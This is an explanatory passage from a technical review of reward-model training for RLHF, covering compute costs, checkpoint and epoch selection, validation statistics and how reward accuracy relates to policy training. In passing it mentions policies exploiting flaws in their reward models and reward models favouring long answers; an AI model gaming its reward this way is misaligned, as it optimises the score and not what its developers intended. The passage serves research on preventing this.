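
Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that one-way attention harms reward models. In a decoder trained on Anthropic's dialogues, accuracy stayed stable until Zang had masked the first 80% of the text, then dropped sharply. Zang attributes this to the decoder's attention. But OpenAssistant's encoder also lost little accuracy when researchers scrambled its prompts, so the cause may instead be preference data in which the better response can be identified without the prompt.

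Zang's remedy adds a penalty that pulls the decoder's attention towards that of an encoder that reads both responses together. With GPT-4o as judge, policies trained with the resulting reward model won 61% to 66% of non-tied comparisons against policies trained with a standard one. Unlike the decoder, the encoder attends in both directions and processes both responses together, so the experiment does not show which difference helped.

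### The cost of scoring

A transformer needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads. Scoring 64 responses of 500 tokens means reading 32,000 tokens, ignoring the prompts:

2 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × 32,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ operations with 0.4 billion parameters

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 32,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations with 8 billion parameters

The larger model needs 20 times as much computation. Whether this matters depends on how much computation the rest of the system needs. An 8-billion-parameter policy also needs about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations to generate the 64 responses, so a reward model of the same size doubles the total, while the small one adds 5%. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, even the 8-billion-parameter reward model adds only 11%. The reward model's share of the waiting time is smaller still, because it processes the whole response at once,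 while the policy generates one token at a time.

The difference matters most when the text already exists, such as when a developer filters a large dataset. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, scoring 10 million responses of 500 tokens each would take about 56 hours with the 8-billion-parameter model and less than three hours with the 0.4-billion-parameter model. The difference also matters when the policy is small or the system has no graphics card.

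The saving comes from small size, though, not from the encoder design. By the same formula, Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter decoder needs only 1.5 times as much computation as a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder. Speed tests in Hugging Face's *Introducing the Ettin Reranker Family* support this. Rerankers score how well a document answers a search query, so they do nearly the same computation as pointwise reward models. The table shows how many query-document pairs each model scored per second.

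| Model | H100 | RTX 3090 | Desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder, 400 million | 1,738 | 429 | 5.2 |
| DeBERTa encoder, 435 million | 867 | 266 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2 decoder, 1.5 billion | 387 | 69 | – |

Much of the Ettin encoder's lead over DeBERTa comes from software that skips padding tokens. Without that software, it scored 864 pairs per second on the H100, almost the same as DeBERTa. On the desktop processor, even the faster encoder would need about 12 seconds for 64 texts.

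Hugging Face trained the Ettin rerankers to imitate the 1.5-billion-parameter decoder's scores. The 1-billion-parameter encoder scored 0.6114 on a search benchmark, against the decoder's 0.6115, and ran 2.4 times as fast. A developer could try the same with a Skywork model as the teacher. The encoder should then learn only the differences between the Skywork model's scores for responses to the same prompt.

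## Choosing a training run and a checkpoint with held-out data

Training the same design twice on the same pairs gives two different reward models, because the scoring head starts from random weights and the software shuffles the pairs. The developer also has to guess a learning rate and a number of epochs. Most developers therefore train several versions and use held-out pairs to pick one. OpenAI ran into most of the difficulties with this approach early, in two projects between 2020 and 2022.

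### OpenAI's summary models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds. The seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, set the head's starting weights and the order of the pairs, both of which affected the results. Every run lasted one epoch, and they kept the reward model that did best on a part of the validation data reserved for development.

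Before splitting the data, the team removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicate posts. It used 1,913 validation posts to choose models and left them out of the published evaluations.

The researchers also chose among reward models using only the more reliable validation labels. Labellers had rated their confidence in each comparison on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which labels would match the researchers' own judgement 80% of the time, and dropped labels below that level. Labels in the training data matched the researchers' judgement about 73% of the time.

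Cleaner labels make a real difference between two models easier to see. Suppose model A agrees with the researchers on 80% of pairs and model B on 78%. If the label errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the two-point lead shrinks to 0.9 points with labels that are right 73% of the time, and to 1.2 points with labels that are right 80% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found, however, that the less confident labels were still worth including in the training data.

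### Comparisons that share a prompt

In its next project, InstructGPT, OpenAI found that even one epoch can be too much. InstructGPT was a set of language models trained to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to provide data for the reward model. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of its accuracy on new ones.

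The cause was repetition. Each of the nine responses appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over the shuffled data can update the weights on the same text eight times. The network can then lower its loss by memorising which texts usually won, without learning what made them better.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together, so that they contribute to the same update, and averaging their losses:

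loss for one prompt = average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over its K(K − 1)/2 pairs

If three responses score 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, in the order the labeller ranked them, the differences are 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2. The three losses are 0.37, 0.51 and 0.26, and their average, 0.38, is the prompt's loss. Lambert notes that averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

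Grouping also saves computation, because the network processes each of the nine responses once and uses the scores in all 36 comparisons. With shuffled pairs, it would process each response eight times. The team reports much better validation accuracy and loss after the change, but gives no figures.

A dataset with only one pair per prompt avoids the problem during the first epoch, but in the second epoch the network trains on every text again.

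### Why the loss rises after the first epoch

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain the overfitting with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the model can set each response's score freely. The training data contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, and one comparison of the first with the third.

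The first response wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, so the loss is lowest when its score is log(731/269) = 1.0 higher, which is the correct gap. The first and third responses are compared only once. If the first wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so training to completion pushes the gap towards infinity. There is a 27% chance that the third wins instead, and training then pushes the gap towards infinity in the wrong direction. In that case the model ranks a poor response far above the best one, and its loss on new comparisons between the two is very large.

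Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, the gap between two items' scores after one update is proportional to the difference in the items' net wins (wins minus losses). The table shows the unlucky case.

| Response | True score | Wins | Losses | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 |
| Second | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

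The first response correctly ranks highest, because one lucky win barely changes the third response's score. The scores are still inaccurate, because the third response now ranks well above the second although the two are equally good.

In real preference data, most pairs occur only once, so nearly every comparison resembles the one with the third response. But a network cannot set each score independently, because the same weights produce the scores for all texts. The example therefore explains why overfitting happens but cannot be used to predict how soon it will start.

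Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the labels during training. After each epoch, every label moves towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

With β = 0.7, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. When the data contains many similar comparisons, the model learns the right gap between the scores before the labels move far. The labels of rare comparisons drift towards 0.5 before the model has learned the gap, and training on those comparisons then stops widening it.

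They tested this on Anthropic's dialogues with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels, with random noise following the Bradley-Terry formula. Under ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs, but the loss kept falling with the changing labels. They chose checkpoints by validation loss and plotted the results on a separate test set. But the simulated labels contain only random errors. If human labellers share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, softening the labels will not remove it.

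### When a second epoch helps

Malik and colleagues tested the one-epoch rule while training about 120 reward models for their work on RewardBench 2. The table gives benchmark scores after one, two and three epochs. Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter open language model, and the Qwen model has 7 billion parameters. The first dataset contains the 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the second contains 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork collection.

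| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, GPT-4o's labels | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, GPT-4o's labels | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, GPT-4o's labels | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork's pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5, GPT-4o's labels | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest one. A third epoch never improved on the second. At a low learning rate, the model probably has not learned all it can from the data after one epoch.

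Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Two of the team's Tulu models, listed with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, scored 60.0 and 59.1, and two Llama models with identical settings scored 72.9 and 71.9. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points from a second epoch therefore look real, but those of 1.1 and 0.3 may not be.

The team picked its 18 best models by their scores on RewardBench 2 itself, so those scores are slightly inflated. It had trained eight of the 18 for two epochs. In the reinforcement learning tests, reward models trained for two or three epochs did about as well as comparable ones trained for one.

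The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes training a preference-based reward model for 30 epochs on feedback for only 2,835 examples and using development data to choose the best version. If each example supplied one comparison, 30 epochs would amount to about 85,000 comparisons, or 1.4 epochs of the 60,700 pairs used to train the 2026 DeBERTa model. One epoch on so few examples would give the network little chance to learn the task. The right number of epochs depends on the learning rate and the size of the dataset, and a developer can find it only by checking against held-out pairs.

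### A procedure for choosing

1. Split the data by prompt, so that all the comparisons from one prompt go into the same split.
2. Remove prompts from the training split that nearly duplicate prompts in the other two.
3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals during each run, including one at the end.
4. Score every checkpoint on the whole validation split, and record which pairs it gets right as well as the total.
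5. Choose a checkpoint by a rule written down before training, such as the highest accuracy, with ties going to the later checkpoint.
6. Measure the chosen checkpoint once on the test split, and report that figure.

The first step matters most when the data comes from rankings. Suppose each prompt has four responses, and so six comparisons, and a developer assigns each comparison to the validation split with 10% probability. For 98% of the validation comparisons, both responses will also appear in training comparisons. A network that has memorised which responses usually won can then do well on the validation split, which hides the overfitting.

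Prompts from the same user may resemble each other, which can also link the splits. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so Ouyang and colleagues split the data by user. They also limited each user to 200 prompts and removed prompts that began with the same long passage.

Training and validation data can also share labellers. In a separate test, the same team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. An ordinary validation split, with the same labellers as the training data, would not show this drop.

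Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for near-duplicates by breaking each question into overlapping strings of 13 characters. They divided the number of strings two questions share by the number that occur in either, and flagged any pair that scored above 0.8. The check flagged none of their 5,819 test questions, though it did find the copies they had planted to test it. Because it would miss reworded questions, they also kept all variants of an original question in the same split.

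### When loss and accuracy pick different checkpoints

The fifth step requires a measure, and the two obvious ones can rank checkpoints differently. In this invented example, two checkpoints from one run score the same ten validation pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the correctly ranked pairs have the same score difference, and so do all the wrongly ranked ones.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
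|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 7, each with a difference of 0.8 | 8, each with a difference of 2.0 |
| Wrong pairs | 3, each with a difference of −0.4 | 2, each with a difference of −3.0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Loss on a correct pair | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Loss on a wrong pair | 0.91 | 3.05 |
| Average loss | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The later checkpoint gets one more pair right, but its average loss is higher than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. Its two confident errors add 6.1 to the total loss, six times as much as its eight correct pairs together. A developer choosing by loss would keep the earlier checkpoint, while one choosing by accuracy would keep the later one.

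Part of the problem is the scale of the scores, which temperature calibration can correct. Dividing the later checkpoint's score differences by 2.3 lowers its loss to 0.59, but calibration would also lower the earlier checkpoint's loss, to 0.48. The later checkpoint's loss remains higher because its errors are larger relative to the score differences on pairs it ranks correctly.

Which measure to use depends on what the scores are for. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the responses, so accuracy is the more natural choice. If a developer needs probabilities or plans to use the scores in reinforcement learning, the size of the errors matters too, so the loss after calibration is worth checking.

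This disagreement between loss and accuracy may explain why researchers have described overfitting so differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models overfit soon after the first epoch, as did Zhu and colleagues, who tracked the loss. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favour long answers, tracked accuracy. Its reward models usually reached their best accuracy within one or two epochs, but accuracy had not fallen significantly even after five. Both patterns are consistent with a model that becomes overconfident while its rankings stay much the same.

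### Early stopping

A developer can also use the validation split to end a run early. Usually, training stops when the chosen measure has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. The same measure is then used both to decide when to stop and to choose the checkpoint. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested in *Don't stop me now* whether one measure works well for both.

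They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, for up to 20,000 epochs, and a 50-layer image network on two collections of pictures. The networks had to sort examples into classes. For each run, the researchers recorded the test score of every checkpoint and calculated how far the chosen one fell short:

gap = (best test score − chosen checkpoint's test score) / best test score

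If the best checkpoint scores 80% and the chosen one 76%, the gap is 5% of the best score. The table gives the gap that 95% of runs stayed within. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and judged by accuracy, with a patience of 20 epochs.

| Data | Measure on the validation split | Chosen after the full run | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
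| Tabular | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Images | Loss | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |

After a full run, accuracy was the better measure to choose by on both kinds of data, and by a wide margin on images. Confident errors probably explain much of that margin. When the researchers instead chose by C-Loss, which limits the penalty for any single error, the gap on images was only 1.6%. But on the tabular data, C-Loss did worse than either measure in the table, with a gap of 19.3%.

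With early stopping, accuracy became a worse guide than loss on the tabular data, probably because accuracy changes only when an example goes from wrong to right. It can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and the patience rule then stops training. Loss also reflects improvements too small to change accuracy.

These gaps overstate what a better selection method could have gained. The researchers picked the best test score after seeing the scores for every epoch, so it is partly due to luck, and no method could reliably match it on new data.

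The Bradley-Terry loss is two-class cross-entropy, so reward models can show the same disagreement between loss and accuracy. The gaps will differ in size, though, because Apicella and colleagues tested no transformers or language tasks. They also trained most of their networks for thousands of epochs, while a reward model usually trains for one to three.

Early stopping also saves little time in such a short run. The 2026 DeBERTa model needed only 1.7 hours for its entire epoch. A developer can let a run like that finish and then choose among the checkpoints, which removes the risk of stopping too soon and lets the learning rate complete its planned decline.

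### How much of a lead is chance

Whatever the measure, a validation split is only a sample of the pairs a reward model might meet. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent pairs typically misses by one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 1.0 percentage point with 2,000 pairs and 3.2 points with 200. Measured accuracy falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, so with 200 pairs it would usually be between 64% and 76%.

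The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt usually are not. Suppose each prompt contributes six pairs, and the correlation between the model's results on any two of them is 0.2. The standard error is then √(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 1.41 times as large as the formula gives, so 2,000 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Comparing two checkpoints is easier than measuring one, because both can score the same pairs. In an invented example, checkpoint A gets 1,400 of 2,000 pairs right (70.0%) and checkpoint B gets 1,430 (71.5%).

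| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,315 | 85 |
| A wrong | 115 | 485 |

On 1,800 pairs the two checkpoints are both right or both wrong, which gives no information about which is better. Only the other 200 count, and B wins those by 115 to 85. The standard error of the difference is approximately

√(115 + 85) / 2,000 = 14.1 / 2,000 = 0.7 points

B's lead of 1.5 points is therefore 2.1 standard errors. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. A developer who looked only at the two totals and treated them as separate samples would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points and dismiss the lead as noise. The fourth step of the procedure keeps the result for every pair to avoid this mistake.

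The advantage is greatest when two models make nearly the same errors, as neighbouring checkpoints of one run often do. Models from different runs tend to disagree more. If A and B disagreed on 600 pairs, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Small held-out splits give noisy comparisons even when both checkpoints are scored on the same pairs. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2.2 percentage points with 200 pairs. A one-point lead equals two standard errors only with about 4,000 pairs.

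### The best of ten equal checkpoints

The best of several validation scores tends to overstate true accuracy, and the bias is larger when the split is smaller. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and their measured accuracies vary independently. On average, the highest measured accuracy will be 1.54 standard errors above 70%, or 71.6% on a split of 2,000 pairs and 75.0% on a split of 200.

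Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias. If any two of the ten rank 10% of pairs differently, as A and B did, the bias is about half as large, at 0.8 points with 2,000 pairs and 2.4 with 200.

The same luck affects comparisons between a winner and a runner-up. Among ten candidates, some pair may well differ by two standard errors by chance, so the paired test above is too lenient when the developer picked the two checkpoints by their scores. The test split removes this bias only if the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

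Chang and colleagues measured this bias. They fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and commonsense questions, and saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints in each of 75 runs. They divided the test questions into two random halves, chose each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half and measured it on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

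### What choosing a checkpoint gains

In the same study, accuracy differed by 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run, so choosing carefully seemed worthwhile. Chang and colleagues used separate validation questions to compare three ways of choosing. The first picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second, which needs no correct answers, finds the answer that most checkpoints give to each question and picks the checkpoint that agrees with the majority most often. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which here measures how improbable the reference answers are under a checkpoint.

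The table shows how many points each method gained on independent test questions compared with choosing by loss and with keeping the last checkpoint. The mathematics results come from 60 runs with about 310 validation examples each, and the commonsense results from 12 new runs with 1,024.

| Method | Mathematics: over loss | Mathematics: over last | Commonsense: over loss | Commonsense: over last |
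|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.71 | +0.01 | +1.05 | +0.09 |
| Agreement | +0.85 | +0.15 | +1.08 | +0.12 |
| Loss | – | −0.70 | – | −0.96 |

Choosing by accuracy or agreement was clearly better than choosing by loss, but neither was reliably better than simply using the last checkpoint. The gains over the last checkpoint are all small enough to be due to chance, but the drops in the bottom row are too large for chance to explain.

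Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on the full validation set, rather than on 32 examples, improved results by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense. With only 32 mathematics examples, the chosen checkpoint scored 0.31 points below the last one, though that difference too could be chance.

Chang and colleagues did not study reward models, so their finding about loss may not apply here. A language model can assign a low probability to a reference answer and still write a correct answer that is worded differently. A reward model's loss and accuracy are both computed from the same score differences, so they should disagree less often. The measurement of selection bias is more likely to apply to reward models, because pairwise accuracy is also a count of right and wrong answers.

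The last checkpoint probably did well because the learning rate fell steadily to the end of each run. Late in such a run the weights change little, so the last checkpoints are similar and usually near the best. Many reward-model runs, including those of Stiennon and colleagues, follow a similar schedule. For a one-epoch run of this kind, the last checkpoint is a sensible default, and a developer should want clear evidence from a large validation split before choosing another.

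Held-out pairs are more useful for comparing whole runs, because the differences are much larger. In the two-epoch results from Malik and colleagues, changing only the learning rate moved the benchmark score from 52.9 to 63.5. Even a small split is enough to detect a difference that large. With the 2026 DeBERTa model, 200 pairs would have been enough to identify the collapsed run.

Agreement between checkpoints may also be useful for selecting reward models, although no one seems to have tried it. Each checkpoint would pick the better response in a set of unlabelled pairs, and the developer would keep the checkpoint whose choices most often matched the majority. Unlabelled pairs take almost no effort to produce. But this method could not reveal a bias that every checkpoint shared, such as favouring long answers.

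Work on the language models themselves suggests choosing a checkpoint by a measure close to the model's eventual use. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on example answers, the validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but reward model scores and human ratings improved with further training. They trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model by its reward score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, likewise found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor starting point for preference training. Choosing the checkpoint by how well it already separated good responses from bad ones raised the final model's win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms.

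For a reward model that will pick the best of 16 responses, the most relevant measure is the quality of the responses it picks from groups of 16. A developer can check this on validation prompts that each have several rated responses. There is no equally simple check for reinforcement learning, where the most accurate checkpoint is not always the best one to train a policy against.

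## The Longformer experiments: when the most accurate checkpoint is not the best to train against

The reward model that ranks held-out answers most accurately may still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported such a case with small encoders in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a policy against a reward model). They trained language models against reward models stopped at different points in training, and the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, but later theory and larger experiments give good reasons to expect such cases.

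### Training against reward models of different accuracy

The reward models were Longformers, encoders that accept up to 4,096 tokens. They scored answers to questions from QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers based on several supplied passages. It has 3,853 examples for training, 500 for validation and 948 for testing. Chen and colleagues trained separate reward models for the three tasks of scoring an answer's relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They used three more, one for each task, to evaluate the finished policies.

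| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The relevance and factuality models made yes-or-no decisions, which became fixed rewards of +0.3 or −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 or −0.5 for factuality. The completeness model gave a continuous score.

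The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, trained first on example answers and then with PPO, using a KL penalty coefficient of 0.3. Training also ended once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed 20, to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in its reward model. This limit is loose, since best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples to reach the same divergence if the figure is in nats per answer.

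Chen and colleagues found that moderately accurate reward models gave the best results on all three tasks and at all three policy sizes. They published the scores only as three-dimensional plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

### Reasons to doubt the result

The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 70% of relevant passages and 70% of irrelevant ones. If one policy writes relevant passages 60% of the time and another 70%, the judge will classify 54% and 58% of their passages as relevant, so a 10-point lead shrinks to four. But judges trained on the same data as the reward models would probably share errors with the most accurate ones. That would favour policies trained against those models, making the paradox look weaker.

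Chen and colleagues also picked out the best runs after seeing the scores. If ten reward models led to equally good policies and only noise separated the results, the most accurate model would come first 10% of the time. Across nine independent comparisons, one for each task and policy size, there would be a 39% chance that the most accurate model never came first. The published settings list a single random seed, so the results do not show how large the noise is.

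Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting caused by very accurate reward models. But they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should score lower. A reward model could still do well on test answers and badly on the new kinds of answers a policy writes during training. They did not report accuracy on those answers.

The rewards showed no consistent pattern either. For T5-small, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness than the most accurate reward model did, but less variable rewards for factuality. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture.

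### Reward variance

A mathematical analysis from the following year offers a better explanation of how an accurate reward model can give poor results. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which make responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If all the responses a policy is likely to write score almost the same, each update has little effect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance for a prompt:

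reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

Both averages weight each of the policy's responses by how often the policy generates it. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about reward variance.

In an invented example, a policy writes three responses with equal probability, and two reward models rank them correctly. Both models give scores from −1 to 1, but model B gives the lower scores only to gibberish that this policy never writes.

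| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Poor | −0.4 | 0.76 |
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Reward variance | 0.24 | 0.00027 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own logit, and training changes that logit at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward)

For the good response, this is 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 with model A and 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.0067 with model B. After one update of this size, the policy writes the good response 40.2% of the time with model A, but only 33.6% with model B.

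Longer training does not close the gap when there is a KL penalty. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy, which weights each response by e^(r/β), produces the good response 11 times as often as the poor one under model A, but only 1.08 times as often under model B.

Best-of-n selection is unaffected, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the policy writes four responses, the good one is among them 80% of the time, and both models then pick it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, since the candidate it scores highest is the best one available.

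For policy-gradient training, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Here the variance is an average over the training prompts. Model B's variance is 900 times lower than model A's, which raises this minimum time about tenfold. The limit applies to both the reward model's score and the gold reward (the score treated as the truth). The proof assumes exact, continuous updates, but real training estimates each update from a few samples.

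Multiplying model B's scores by 30 would remove the difference in this example. But in real training, scaling up the rewards also scales up the sampling noise, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this scaling did not change their results. GRPO rescales rewards similarly when it divides by the standard deviation of each group. It would treat models A and B alike here, but it would also magnify small score differences that are only errors.

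### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to provide the gold reward.

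The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many training pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with the squeezed one and the gold reward, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
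|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, training against a learned reward model could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly, but with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

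After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because of the squeezed model, which the team designed to be accurate but slow.

High variance is not enough on its own either. In a second experiment, the team used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Its scores rose the most during training, but the gold reward did not rise with them because the model was too inaccurate.

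Reward variance could explain part of the Longformer result. A relevance reward is always +0.3 or −0.3, so its variance depends only on the share of a policy's passages that pass. The variance is 0.09 if half pass, but only 0.017 if 95% do. A less accurate classifier that rejects more passages might therefore speed up training. Chen and colleagues' figures cannot be used to test this, because they seem to describe how rewards varied over a training run, not among responses to the same prompt.

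### Errors that do no harm

Ordinary accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how different errors affect policy-gradient training and found that some are harmless and a few help.

This is because, under the update rule, a wrong score changes little if the policy hardly ever writes the response. An error also tends to be harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training will make that response less probable anyway. The most harmful error is to score a bad response above the best one. Giving a bad response a middling score can also slow training if the policy writes that response often.

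An error can help when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, which gives these rates of change:

best response: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014

mediocre response: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.37

The mediocre response's logit rises 26 times as fast as the best response's, so the policy soon generates the mediocre response nearly all the time and then improves very slowly. If the reward model had wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, only the best response's logit would rise. Shang and colleagues prove that the correct score can delay improvement for arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

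A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt carried two extra instructions, such as to begin the response with a verb. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for following each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In such cases, rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both.

### Harm-aware accuracy

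Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. For a prompt with one chosen response and one or more rejected ones, the reward model counts as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of the chosen score and the policy's average score

Suppose the chosen response scores 0.2 and a rejected one 0.5, which ordinary accuracy counts as an error. Harm-aware accuracy excludes this error if the policy's own responses to the prompt average 0.7, because training is then unlikely to make the rejected response more common, but includes it if they average 0.3. The measure therefore depends on the policy, so a developer has to sample some of the policy's responses to compute it.

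To test the measure, the team trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, and using it to choose the reward model usually lost less of the possible gain.

The predictions were still poor, with all correlations below 0.4 and some negative. With 13 reward models, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.56 in either direction, so none of these results clearly differs from zero on its own. The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that similar trends appeared with another set of prompts, another gold reward and a GPT model as judge. The team also tried giving less weight to responses the policy rarely generates, as the theory suggests, but this did not consistently help.

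Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the gain than accuracy on examples from the prompts used to train the policy.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Individual results from Malik and colleagues show that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 selection much better than they predict the results of reinforcement learning. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. The policy, a Tulu model, averaged 54.1 before reinforcement learning.

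| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

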